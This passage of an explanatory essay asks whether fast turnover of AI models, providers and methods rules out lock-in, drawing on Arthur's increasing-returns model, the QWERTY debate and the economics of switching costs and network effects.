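# Does rapid turnover in AI count against lock-in?

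## The argument from turnover and the terms it uses

Lock-in is a state in which people keep choosing an established option because the expense and effort of switching outweigh the benefits of a better alternative. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, although economists dispute whether any rival layout was better. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is heading for lock-in. Some expect the choices that developers, companies and governments make now to persist, so that today's mistakes will be hard to correct. Others reply that the field replaces its methods every few years, so no early choice stays in place long enough to become hard to reverse. This reply is the argument from turnover, where turnover means the replacement of one option by another that does the same job.

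Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a version of the first view. He argues that early choices about the design, data, training and governance of AI systems will shape the properties of later systems, leaving lasting traces that he calls "foundational imprints". His examples include the safety rules that leading companies build into their models, and the refusal of some Chinese models to discuss politically sensitive subjects, which fits China's binding rules on content. These examples are good evidence that models from different companies and countries behave differently today, but weaker evidence that the differences will survive into later generations. Jedlička himself says only that they may.

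Path dependence is broader than lock-in. An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes the two by severity. Under path dependence, a past decision can make one later choice more expensive than another, while under lock-in it puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. The economic definition above is a little looser, since an alternative may be available to buy and still not be worth the trouble of switching. On either definition, rapid turnover could rule out lock-in without ruling out path dependence. A new method may completely replace an old one and still be shaped by the data, machines and skills that people built up around the old one.

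The dispute matters for catastrophic risk because, if early choices stick, people get fewer chances to fix them. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets one real attempt at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith stresses that developers can learn beforehand from failures that people survive. But those lessons help only if developers can still change what they build.

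### Models and how people reach them

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many rounds of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Its weights, the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, determine what it does. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over very large amounts of data. The result is a model, which is a particular network with particular weights.

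Most of the models discussed here are language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into pre-training and post-training. For a chat system, pre-training is the long stage in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training includes the further work that gets it to follow instructions. The glossary in *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the same sequence.

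An architecture is the design of a network, meaning which operations it performs and how they connect. Two models can share an architecture and differ in every weight. The dominant architecture for language is the transformer, which dates from 2017. In a transformer, each position in a text can draw directly on information from other positions. A training method is a procedure for setting the weights, and developers can change it without changing the architecture.

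A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so the label keeps passing to newer models. Most people who use one don't have a copy of it. They reach it through a provider, a company that sells access to a model, usually through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and receives the answer. For *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers asked two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, to write the weights of a small neural network that steers a tractor. They sent both models identical messages through the companies' public APIs, but the requests differed in some practical ways. For example, OpenAI's server kept the running conversation, while the researchers re-sent the full conversation to Anthropic's server at every turn.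 Anyone who moves a program from one provider to another has to deal with such differences.

Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without a provider. Users can also alter the model, and some remove its safety restrictions. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on self-hosted models, describes a shift away from providers' closed models, which used to dominate the field, as open-weight models have become more capable.

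### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument from turnover runs as follows.

1. Lock-in needs strong increasing returns to adoption or high switching costs.
2. Researchers replace AI's architectures and training methods quickly.
3. Rivals and open-weight models soon match the leader.
4. Users can change provider cheaply.
5. What holds now will still hold when AI is transformative, that is, when it changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

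Therefore early choices in AI will not lock in.

An option has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more valuable or cheaper as more people use it. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) gives Microsoft Windows as an example. Developers had to write for Windows because it had almost all the users, and users had to buy it because it had almost all the developers. A switching cost is the money, working time, stored data or habits a user must spend or give up to move from one option to another. Either could cause lock-in, so a defender of the argument has to show that both are weak or absent in AI.

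Premise 2 addresses this indirectly, through the track record, and leaves the causes of turnover open. If researchers have repeatedly abandoned established methods, as they did when they moved to transformers, then whatever advantage those methods gained from wide use was too small to keep researchers from switching.

The claim that rivals soon catch up bears more directly on increasing returns. If each new customer made the leading model better in a way that competitors could not copy, the leader should pull away. In February 2026 Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with frontier models of roughly equal ability, overtaking one another every few weeks, and he knew of no mechanism that would give one of them a permanent lead. He added that this might change if models kept learning from their users after release, so that each customer could improve them, or if private data favoured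 whoever already had the most of it.

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur judge that switching costs between models are very low, partly because routing tools let a program send its requests to any of several providers. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) makes a similar judgement about companies that write their own software with AI, because several providers offer comparable models and a company's code remains usable when it leaves one of them. But this evidence is about access to a bare model. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to create switching costs in the products they sell on top of their models, for example through assistants that accumulate a customer's documents and working procedures. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, a firm that buys finished business software arguably becomes more dependent on the vendor once the vendor adds AI features.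 Premise 4 could therefore hold for APIs but not for many of the products through which people use AI.

Premise 1 leaves out choices that persist because somebody with authority keeps them in place. Jedlička cites Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, a political decision that settled a contest between railways with different widths of track. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on which events this century could affect the very long run, makes the more general point that people in power may shape a society in a certain way and keep doing so because they are unwilling to change course, even though they could. A defender of the turnover argument can answer that a law is a switching cost too, since breaking it brings penalties. That is fair, but once switching costs include legal and political ones, the ease of moving from one provider to another no longer shows that switching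 costs are low.

The same essay uses a definition of lock-in, from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, that would weaken the argument further. They count a feature of the world as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run drops sharply, though the feature may keep changing after that. AI models could therefore replace one another every month even after some larger matter, such as which country ends up dominant, had become hard to alter. The turnover argument is strongest against economic lock-in, in which a technology persists because its users keep it in place.

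Premise 5 extends the other premises to a period that nobody has observed. Forethought objects to this kind of step with the analogy of a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins even though the ball always ends up in a single slot. The analogy shows only that constant change in the past does not guarantee constant change later. Expecting change to stop requires a separate reason. Narayanan and Kapur raise a related doubt based on the industry's economics. They think the current market is transitional and expect its structure to look very different once it matures, although they also think the frontier will stay competitive.

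### Four things that can turn over

The conclusion is also broader than the premises, because it covers early choices in general, while the evidence in premises 2 to 4 concerns methods, models and providers. At least four things in AI can turn over separately: the leading model, the leading company, the method (an architecture together with a way of training it), and the foundations beneath the method, such as chips, software libraries and shared formats.

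When the leading company improves on its own best model, only the leading model changes. If a competitor overtakes it, the leading company changes too, but the method may not. Narayanan and Kapur observe that the leading companies have adopted the main methods of improving models at almost the same time. These include making models larger, letting them compute for longer before they answer, and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Shared methods probably help rivals catch up so fast, since a company building much the same thing as the leader has less to discover for itself. Rapid turnover among companies is therefore compatible with very little turnover in method, and may to some extent depend on it.

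Methods can in turn change while their foundations stay the same. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this could happen with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many similar calculations at once. These chips suit transformers, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers. An architecture that trains efficiently on the available chips attracts larger implementations, better tools and more investment, which improve it and make it more attractive still. The researcher Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for the underlying idea that a research idea may win because it fits the machines of its day. *The Giant Hippocampus* rightly adds that the transformer's good fit with GPUs does not prove that any other architecture was better. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) finds similar reinforcement among development tools, training data, benchmarks (standard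 tests of ability) and engineers' skills.

This feedback is a form of increasing returns to adoption, which is a source of lock-in under premise 1, and it operates at a layer that premises 2 to 4 do not cover. A layer is one level of the system that AI runs on, from chips at the bottom to applications at the top. Stability at one layer can even make turnover at another easier. *OllamaDrama* notes that Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API. Because the format stays the same, software written for OpenAI's models can switch to a quite different model with little rewriting.

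### Replacement and addition

New methods and products appear constantly in AI, but many of them don't replace anything. A railway that exchanges its steam locomotives for electric ones replaces the locomotives, but the electric wires it hangs above the line are an addition to the track, whose gauge stays the same. Roughly, a new option is a replacement if it would still do the job without the old one, and an addition if it wouldn't.

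The difference matters most for the claim that researchers replace architectures and training methods quickly. A long list of inventions supports that claim only to the extent that older methods have gone out of use. Additions may even count against the claim, because developers who wanted to abandon an old method would have to rebuild everything they had built on it.

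## How lock-in arises: Arthur's model and the QWERTY dispute

Premise 1 of the argument from turnover, that lock-in needs strong increasing returns to adoption or high switching costs, draws on economic work from the 1980s. The economic historian Paul David told the story of the typewriter keyboard, and the economist W. Brian Arthur built a mathematical model of competing technologies. Their main critics, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, accept that old choices often persist but deny that markets stay with a bad choice when people could profitably change it.

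### David's three conditions

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) names three features of a production system that together cause lock-in. Technical interrelatedness means that each part works only with matching parts. For example, a typist who has memorised one keyboard layout needs a machine with that layout. Economies of scale make the whole system cheaper to use as it spreads, which is a form of increasing returns to adoption. Quasi-irreversibility of investment means that people cannot recover most of what they put into the system, including the time spent learning it.

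Railways show why all three matter. In a survey of path dependence, the economic historian Douglas Puffert points out that none of the early nineteenth-century equipment built for a particular gauge is still in use. Yet over half the world's railway routes still use the gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, which George Stephenson carried over from coal tramways near Newcastle. If durable equipment had been the only obstacle, railways could have changed gauge when the equipment wore out. But track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit whatever is still in service. New lines also nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to.

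### Arthur's model

Arthur asked what happens when two technologies that both improve with use compete for the same adopters, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in its published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks technology A or B and keeps it. Half of them, the R-adopters, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-adopters, prefer B.

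An adopter's payoff from a technology is a + r·n. Here a is what the technology is worth to that person when nobody else has it, n is the number of people who have already adopted it, and r is the value that each of them adds. In Puffert's version of the model, each earlier adoption adds 0.1 and each type starts with a preference gap of 2:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | 10 + 0.1·nA | 8 + 0.1·nB |
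| S-adopter | 8 + 0.1·nA | 10 + 0.1·nB |

At the start, an S-adopter gets 10 from B and 8 from A. Once 60 people have adopted A and 30 have adopted B, an S-adopter gets 14 from A and 13 from B, and so picks A. S-adopters switch to A when A's lead, d = nA − nB, exceeds the preference gap divided by the gain per adoption, which is 2/0.1 = 20. R-adopters switch to B when B leads by more than 20.

Until then, every R-adopter raises d by one and every S-adopter lowers it by one. Since both types are equally likely to arrive next, d follows a random walk, like the running score in a series of coin tosses. The walk ends at 21 or −21, which are called absorbing barriers. At a lead of 21, the next adopter chooses A whatever their type, which widens the lead, so everyone after that chooses A too. The walk is certain to reach one of the barriers eventually, but nobody can know beforehand which one.

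The odds are easy to work out. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical exposition, treats the problem as a version of gambler's ruin, in which a gambler plays until he is either broke or has won everything. Call the current lead x, the upper barrier nS and the lower barrier nR. At any lead between the barriers, A's chance of winning is the average of its chances one step up and one step down. The chance must therefore rise in a straight line from 0 at the lower barrier to 1 at the upper one:

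P(A wins) = (x − nR)/(nS − nR) = (x + 21)/42

From an even start this gives one half. If the first ten adopters are all R-adopters, it rises to 31/42, or 74 per cent. The average number of adoptions still to come before lock-in is 21² − x², or 441 from an even start, provided that an adopter who is exactly indifferent follows their own taste. If lock-in to A came after exactly 441 adoptions, A would have 231 adopters and B 210, so a market can be locked in when the leader's share is only 52 per cent.

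If each adoption added only 0.01, the lead would have to exceed 200, and lock-in would take about 40,000 adoptions on average, some ninety times as many as before. With increasing returns that weak, new technologies might well arrive and restart the contest before either technology locked in. The order of arrival also decides the outcome only when the two groups are close to equal in size. With the original increment, A wins about 70 per cent of the time if 51 per cent of arrivals prefer it, and more than 98 per cent of the time if 55 per cent do.

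The order in which adopters arrive has no lasting effect on market shares unless returns increase with adoption. With constant returns (r = 0), adopters always choose the technology they naturally prefer, and with diminishing returns they turn to whichever technology is behind. In both cases, each technology ends up with about half the market.

Reversing lock-in gets more expensive over time, as A's lead grows. Just after lock-in, when A leads by 21, an S-adopter gains only 0.1 by choosing A over B, so a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would bring that person back to B. At a lead of 120, the subsidy would have to exceed 10. This is why Arthur concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo lock-in.

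Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. Adopters cannot delay their choice, nobody owns or promotes either technology, and no third technology appears, so the model leaves out a newcomer that keeps improving. He also noted that lock-in can fail to occur if extra users eventually stop improving either technology, because the two can then share the market indefinitely.

### How the worse option can win

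In the example above neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur constructed another in which all adopters have the same payoffs and B is much the better choice for a large group:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 25 | 31 |

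The first person to arrive would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A. As more people adopt A, its payoff rises while B's stays at 4, so everyone else chooses A too. B never gets a user, although its payoff would have matched A's after 30 adoptions and exceeded it after that. If the payoffs rise in steps of ten adopters, 100 people who all choose A receive 1,450 in total, while 100 people who all choose B would receive 1,750.

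In a footnote to their critique of Arthur in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis observe that the order of arrival makes no difference in this example, as Arthur himself says. Technology A wins whoever comes first, so the example has lock-in without path dependence. The random walk has path dependence but no obvious loss. To show that an accident of history left people with a worse technology, one must establish both the accident and the loss, as David tried to do in his account of QWERTY.

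### David's account of QWERTY

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington, the arms maker, put the machine into production in 1873. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, so QWERTY was not yet dominant. Several rivals then appeared with mechanisms that avoided jamming. Some of them had the "Ideal" keyboard, which put in one row ten letters that could spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering had removed the need to arrange keys to prevent jams.

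David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted from the start to Remington's keyboard. Firms bought the machines but had little reason to pay for training that a typist could take to another employer. Typists therefore learned the layout they expected to find in offices, and offices bought the layout that typists knew. It was cheaper for rival manufacturers to change their keys than for trained typists to relearn, so the manufacturers gave way. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

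Besides explaining how QWERTY became the standard by accident and why it lasted, David wrote that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence, he cited the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who retrained on it gained enough speed to cover the cost of the training within ten days of full-time work.

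### The case for QWERTY

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They retold the argument for general readers in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), which describes their long search for the Navy report and the faults they found in it.

The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the Navy's report measured the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests counts some of the early improvement as part of the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the difference in method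 alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The report also doesn't explain how the Navy chose the typists. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, later reported that the experiment had been run by Dvorak himself, who was then a naval officer and held the patent on the keyboard.

Strong carried out his own test in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, a US government agency. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. They then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. His test is good evidence about whether an employer should retrain its staff, since it compared the employer's two options, but it is weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn, because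 all the typists had years of QWERTY habits.

Ergonomic studies avoid part of that difficulty by analysing the movements of hands and fingers. Puffert reports that the studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis give Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. For someone who types an hour every working day, a 4 per cent gain in speed would save about ten hours a year. If retraining were as slow as in Strong's study, that person would spend more than a hundred hours on it before typing any faster. It is then sensible to stay with QWERTY even if Dvorak is somewhat better, and doing so is a clear case of lock-in as defined here.

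The critics were less successful against David's account of how QWERTY won. They attacked a popular story that a single typing contest, held in Cincinnati in 1888, decided the outcome, and they found newspaper reports of fast typists on rival machines. Puffert replies that David gave the contest only a modest role, as a demonstration of touch typing at a time when schools taught it only for QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with the schools. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but offered no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was taking over. Their evidence that manufacturers ran placement services for typists concerns practice as late as 1923, a generation later.

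Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, met their users' needs and solved the technical problems of their time very efficiently. If so, QWERTY may have won on merit rather than by accident, though that would not explain why it survived after those technical problems had gone.

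### Degrees of path dependence and the foresight objection

Liebowitz and Margolis also made a theoretical objection that would apply even if QWERTY were a bad keyboard. They divided path dependence into three degrees according to the harm involved and illustrated them with the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats.

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. If the formats had been equally good and VHS had won by chance, the past would have shaped the outcome at no cost to anyone.
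- Second-degree path dependence leads to a result that people regret but could not have foreseen. This would apply if Betamax had turned out to be better only after everyone had bought VHS.
- Third-degree path dependence leads to a worse result that people could have avoided with what they knew, or could still profitably correct. This would apply if most buyers had preferred Betamax from the start but each had been unaware that the others did too.

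The examples are hypothetical, since Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS won because its tapes ran longer. They argue that only third-degree path dependence counts as a market failure, and that it should be rare because anyone who can see a better option has a reason to bring it about.

Arthur's example shows how this could work. Suppose a company owns B, knows the payoffs and expects 100 customers, while nobody owns A. As long as A has no users, it is worth 10 to a newcomer. To make up the shortfall, the company must pay 6 to each of its first ten customers and 3 to each of the next ten, a total of 90. From the 31st customer onwards, B is worth more than 10, and the company can charge up to 840 in total for the difference. If A also has an owner, that owner can subsidise early users too, but B creates more value to pay for the subsidies, 1,750 against 1,450. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090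 for B, apparently an arithmetic error.) The objection is strong where someone owns the better technology and can recognise it early.

It is weaker for technologies without an owner. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if everyone knew the payoffs and expected many adopters, everyone would choose B. But if people already use A, and each person's payoff depends on how many others use the same technology, anyone who moves to B alone gets the payoff of a lone user, however good B would be for the whole group. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) describes the same problem for keyboards. A firm that switches by itself pays for retraining and loses the benefit of using what everyone else uses. Knowing that B is better is therefore not enough unless users also have some way to move together. Arthur adds that foresight may even make lock-in more likely, because people who expect a technology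 to win have a reason to adopt it now.

David rejected the three degrees in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) and, at greater length, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000). He asks what would keep people where they were if everyone knew that a change would leave them better off after all its costs. On that definition, serious lock-in is rare because rational people would already have left it, so we can learn little about the economy from its rarity. David uses the term for any stable state, good, bad or neither, that a system cannot leave without an outside shock. He adds that people might never have faced the costs of leaving if they had chosen differently at the start.

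Another reply, which Puffert traces to David's arguments in the 1980s, is that lock-in may come before anyone knows the payoffs of the alternatives. In Arthur's example, B improves only through use, so if nobody uses it, nobody sees what it could become. The people who made the early choices often had no idea what would later depend on them. David notes that Remington's engineers did not foresee touch-typing manuals. Liebowitz and Margolis would class such cases as second-degree path dependence and say that nobody made an error, given what people knew. That may be fair to the people who chose, but everyone who comes later still has to live with the result. Second-degree path dependence would therefore be enough to justify fears about early choices in AI. David advises governments to keep options open and gather information until more is known about where each path leads, rather than pick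 winners.

Puffert also objects that the three degrees leave out who gains and who loses. Two outcomes can be equally efficient and still make different firms rich. In AI, it could matter a great deal which company or country ends up ahead, even if their systems were equally good.

### Persistence and its cost

The two sides disagree less about the keyboard itself than their tone suggests. Puffert thinks David was right that history left the world with a somewhat less efficient layout, and that Liebowitz and Margolis were right that switching would cost more than it is worth. QWERTY has clearly persisted, but it is not clear that its persistence has caused a large loss. David (1999) argued in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that the sceptics should have to prove the loss is small, since economic theory gives no assurance that markets select the best option under increasing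 returns. Even if he is right about the burden of proof, the size of the loss would still be unknown.

Britain's coal wagons are a better candidate for costly lock-in. Railways there kept using very small wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Scott that modern wagons would have saved about 56 per cent of railway operating costs. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, regulation obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings would have been small until most of the old wagons had been replaced. They were replaced only after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for customers, and Scott did not work out whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the rules earlier. Still, the case suggests that large losses are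 most likely where ownership is divided and the law protects the existing arrangement.

In *Typing Errors*, Liebowitz and Margolis also made an early version of the argument from turnover. They wrote that theories of lock-in clash with a long record of technical progress, in which personal computers replaced mainframes, Windows replaced DOS and computers replaced typewriters. The last example works against them, because computers kept the typewriter's QWERTY keyboard. David argues that change in one part of an economy does not rule out a costly lock-in elsewhere. But he concedes that keyboards and railway gauges are unusually stable, and that most locked-in arrangements face disruption more often than these two examples suggest.

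## How much better a newcomer must be to break lock-in

Arthur's model leaves out newcomers that keep improving. In a fast-moving field, one may become good enough to attract users despite the incumbent's lead. The argument from turnover assumes this happens quickly in AI. How long it takes depends on how much better the newcomer must be and on what the incumbent does in the meantime.

### A condition for displacement

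The condition below is only an illustration, built on Arthur's payoffs. An incumbent technology has quality a, and each of its n users adds r to its value for the next one. Moving to another technology costs c. A newcomer has no users yet, and its quality at time t is b(t). It wins its first adopter when

b(t) > a + r·n + c

Suppose that a = 10 and r = 0.1, that the incumbent has 90 users, and that c = 0, as it is for somebody choosing for the first time. The newcomer then needs a quality of 19. If it starts at 10, level with the incumbent, it must become 1.9 times as good. That takes about 22 years if it improves by 3 per cent a year, 2.4 years at 30 per cent and 11 months at 100 per cent. These figures assume that the incumbent doesn't improve, and the table shows how the wait changes if it does.

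| Newcomer's yearly improvement | 3% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent stands still | 22 years | 2.4 years | 11 months |
| Incumbent improves at half that rate | 31 years | 3.6 years | 17 months |
| Incumbent gains 30 users a year | 124 years | 4.5 years | 14 months |
| Incumbent improves just as fast | never | never | never |

An incumbent's developers can keep pace with a newcomer by finding improvements of their own, or by copying the newcomer's in a form that works with everything their users already have. Either way, a rises along with b and the newcomer gets no closer to breaking lock-in. Its chances depend on how fast it gains on the incumbent through improvements that the incumbent cannot match. A field in which every product doubles in quality each year could therefore be as locked in as one that barely changes.

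Rapid improvement across the field helps a newcomer if the benefit of the installed base (the people who already use the incumbent) stays fixed. In this example, that benefit is 9 units and the newcomer is always 20 per cent better than the incumbent. When the incumbent's quality is 10, the newcomer's advantage is only 2, which is too small. The advantage reaches 9 when the incumbent's quality reaches 45, and after that the newcomer wins. If both improve by 30 per cent a year, this takes just under six years. But the installed base may also become more valuable as people write better tools for the incumbent. If its value grows in proportion to the incumbent's quality, a 20 per cent advantage will never be enough.

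*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the economics of switching costs and network effects, cites a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, then head of the chipmaker Intel, that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better". In the example, a newcomer would have to be that much better if the incumbent had 900 users. A newcomer that doubled in quality every year would get there in 3.3 years, and one that improved by 3 per cent a year would take 78 years. Grove's figure is only an executive's impression, but it suggests that the 1.9 in the example may be low for products with strong network effects.

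### Waiting for others to move

Economists speak of excess inertia when users stay with an old technology even though switching would benefit them as a group after switching costs. Suppose everyone in the example already uses the incumbent and faces a switching cost of 2. If they all moved together, they would keep the benefit of one another's adoption, so they would gain once the newcomer's quality passed 12. Someone who moved alone would also lose the 9 units of that benefit, so the newcomer's quality would have to pass 21. Between 12 and 21, everyone would be better off if they all moved, but nobody has a reason to go first.

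In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed how this can happen when a transition has to be gradual. Those who move early bear most of the burden of temporary incompatibility. Farrell and Saloner compared potential switchers to penguins that want to dive for fish but fear that the first one in will meet a predator. They also compared them to horses tied to one another, which stand still because none can move independently and staying put is the obvious default.

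Better information helps an industry escape lock-in, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that an industry cannot get trapped in an inferior standard if its firms have complete information and identical preferences, but that it can if information is incomplete. In a later model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz, which Farrell and Klemperer describe, a little uncertainty about timing is enough to trap the firms. Suppose two firms each get 10 a day from the old technology if both use it, and a firm using it alone gets 4. With the new technology, each would get 11 if both used it, and a firm using it alone would get 1. Both would gain from moving together. Each firm picks a date, but its actual move may come slightly earlier or later. The firm that moves first loses 9 a day until the other follows, while the second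 loses 7 a day by being late. If each is equally likely to be first, a firm reduces its average loss by choosing a slightly later date, so both keep putting off the date and neither ever moves.

An incumbent's owner can exploit this hesitation with a temporary discount. Suppose the newcomer's quality has reached 19.5, just above the threshold of 19. If the owner gives each of the next six customers a discount of 1, all six choose the incumbent. It then has 96 users and is worth 19.6 at full price, so the discount can end. Farrell and Saloner found that temporary price cuts can keep a newcomer out permanently. The tactic is much weaker against a newcomer that keeps improving. If the newcomer's quality grew by 30 per cent a year, it would pass 19.6 within about a week, and the owner would have to start discounting again.

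Farrell and Klemperer point out that rapid market growth also weakens inertia, because existing users matter less relative to new ones. If 100 people a year adopted the newcomer and nobody else joined the incumbent, the newcomer would make up a deficit of 90 users in about eleven months, so its first adopters would be isolated only briefly. Large adopters can also speed up the switch to a newcomer, since they lose less by going first and others are more likely to follow them. AI has a fast-growing market and some very large customers, so both conditions seem to favour turnover there.

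### Leaving too soon

Farrell and Saloner's 1986 paper also describes the opposite danger, excess momentum, in which users abandon an incumbent too readily. Suppose 30 new users arrive together, agree on a common choice and know that the 90 existing users will stay put. They prefer the newcomer once its quality exceeds 19. But if existing users also benefit from later adopters, each of the 90 loses 3 units of benefit when the new users choose the newcomer. That is a total of 270, or 9 per new user, so the newcomer is better for everyone taken together only if its quality exceeds 28. Between 19 and 28, the new users still choose it and leave the existing users stranded.

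*Product Introduction with Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1992) likewise gives conditions under which a market rushes into new, incompatible technologies. Farrell and Klemperer's explanation centres on buyers' expectations. If the owner of a clearly better product can cut its price whenever it falls a little behind, buyers expect that product to win whatever a few other people choose. They then look at quality more than past market share, so a modest lead in users does little to protect an established product. Farrell and Klemperer still think markets more often favour established products. The early subsidies that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on require a good forecast and somebody willing to finance them.

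Liebowitz and Margolis call a market a serial monopoly when one product holds most of the sales until a better one replaces it. Their examples come from software, where Puffert reports they found that superior products had no trouble winning. In word processing, for example, WordPerfect sought compatibility with WordStar, the dominant program before it, and later fought compatibility with its own challengers.

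Serial monopoly is good evidence that lock-in can end, but it does little to show that increasing returns are weak, since strong increasing returns are one reason a single product holds most of the market at a time. A new leader may appear because the old one had little protection, or because the newcomer was good enough to overcome considerable protection. A list of successful newcomers also leaves out those that failed. In the example, a newcomer with a quality of 18 is 80 per cent better than the incumbent and still attracts nobody. Even with frequent turnover, many worthwhile improvements may therefore be lost because they are too small to displace the incumbent.

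### Compatibility and gateways

If a newcomer works with everything the incumbent's users have, its adopters also get the benefit r·n, so that term drops out of the comparison. In the example, the newcomer then wins if its quality exceeds 10. Partial compatibility lowers the threshold proportionally, so a converter that preserved two-thirds of the benefit would reduce it from 19 to 13. People can also use both products at once, which economists call multi-homing, so they can try the newcomer without giving up the incumbent.

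Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn (1988) called devices that connect otherwise incompatible systems gateway technologies. They studied the competition between direct and alternating current in early electricity supply. The rotary converter turned one kind of current into the other, so alternating-current power stations could supply equipment built for direct current. Alternating current, the newer system, could spread without everyone having to scrap their older equipment first. A gateway can thus speed up the replacement of one part of a system while prolonging the life of another.

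Firms do not always want gateways. Farrell and Klemperer observe that each firm wants its own customers to be able to reach its rivals' users, but not the reverse, and that a firm with a large installed base has the most to lose from full compatibility. In the early years of competition in American telephony, the dominant Bell system refused to connect with small independent companies. The firm with the new product may resist too, since Katz and Shapiro found that it is biased against compatibility. But in a model by Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009), firms that start with installed bases of similar size choose to make their products compatible, provided that network effects are not too strong. The companies that sell frontier models are closer to this situation, since several of them are roughly level.

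Compatibility makes turnover harder to interpret. Farrell and Klemperer note that a standard shared by a whole market may slow the arrival of incompatible products, whereas being able to combine parts from different makers encourages people to improve the parts. OpenAI's API format, which also works with quite different models, allows this kind of combination.

### Why some replacements take three years and others eleven

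Better technologies can spread slowly even without network effects. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) studied lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon chips. Ten new generations went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Chipmakers were eager for finer features, and each new generation could print finer ones than the dominant generation. Yet some became dominant almost at once, others took about a decade, and three never became dominant.

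Adner and Kapoor explain the difference by two factors. The first is whether the new machine could deliver its full performance immediately or had to wait for complements, the other products a chipmaker must use with it. In lithography these are the mask, which carries the circuit pattern, and the resist, a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. The second is how much the old technology could still improve. They interviewed 32 industry experts, counted articles about mask and resist problems in the leading trade journal, and used machine specifications to calculate how far each old generation improved after its challenger went on sale. They measured the time from a new generation's first sale to the year it outsold the old one.

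| | Old technology improved little | Old technology improved a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Complements ready | 4 cases, 3 years on average | 1 case, 7 years |
| Complements not ready | 2 cases, never took over | 3 cases, more than 11 years on average, including one that had not taken over |

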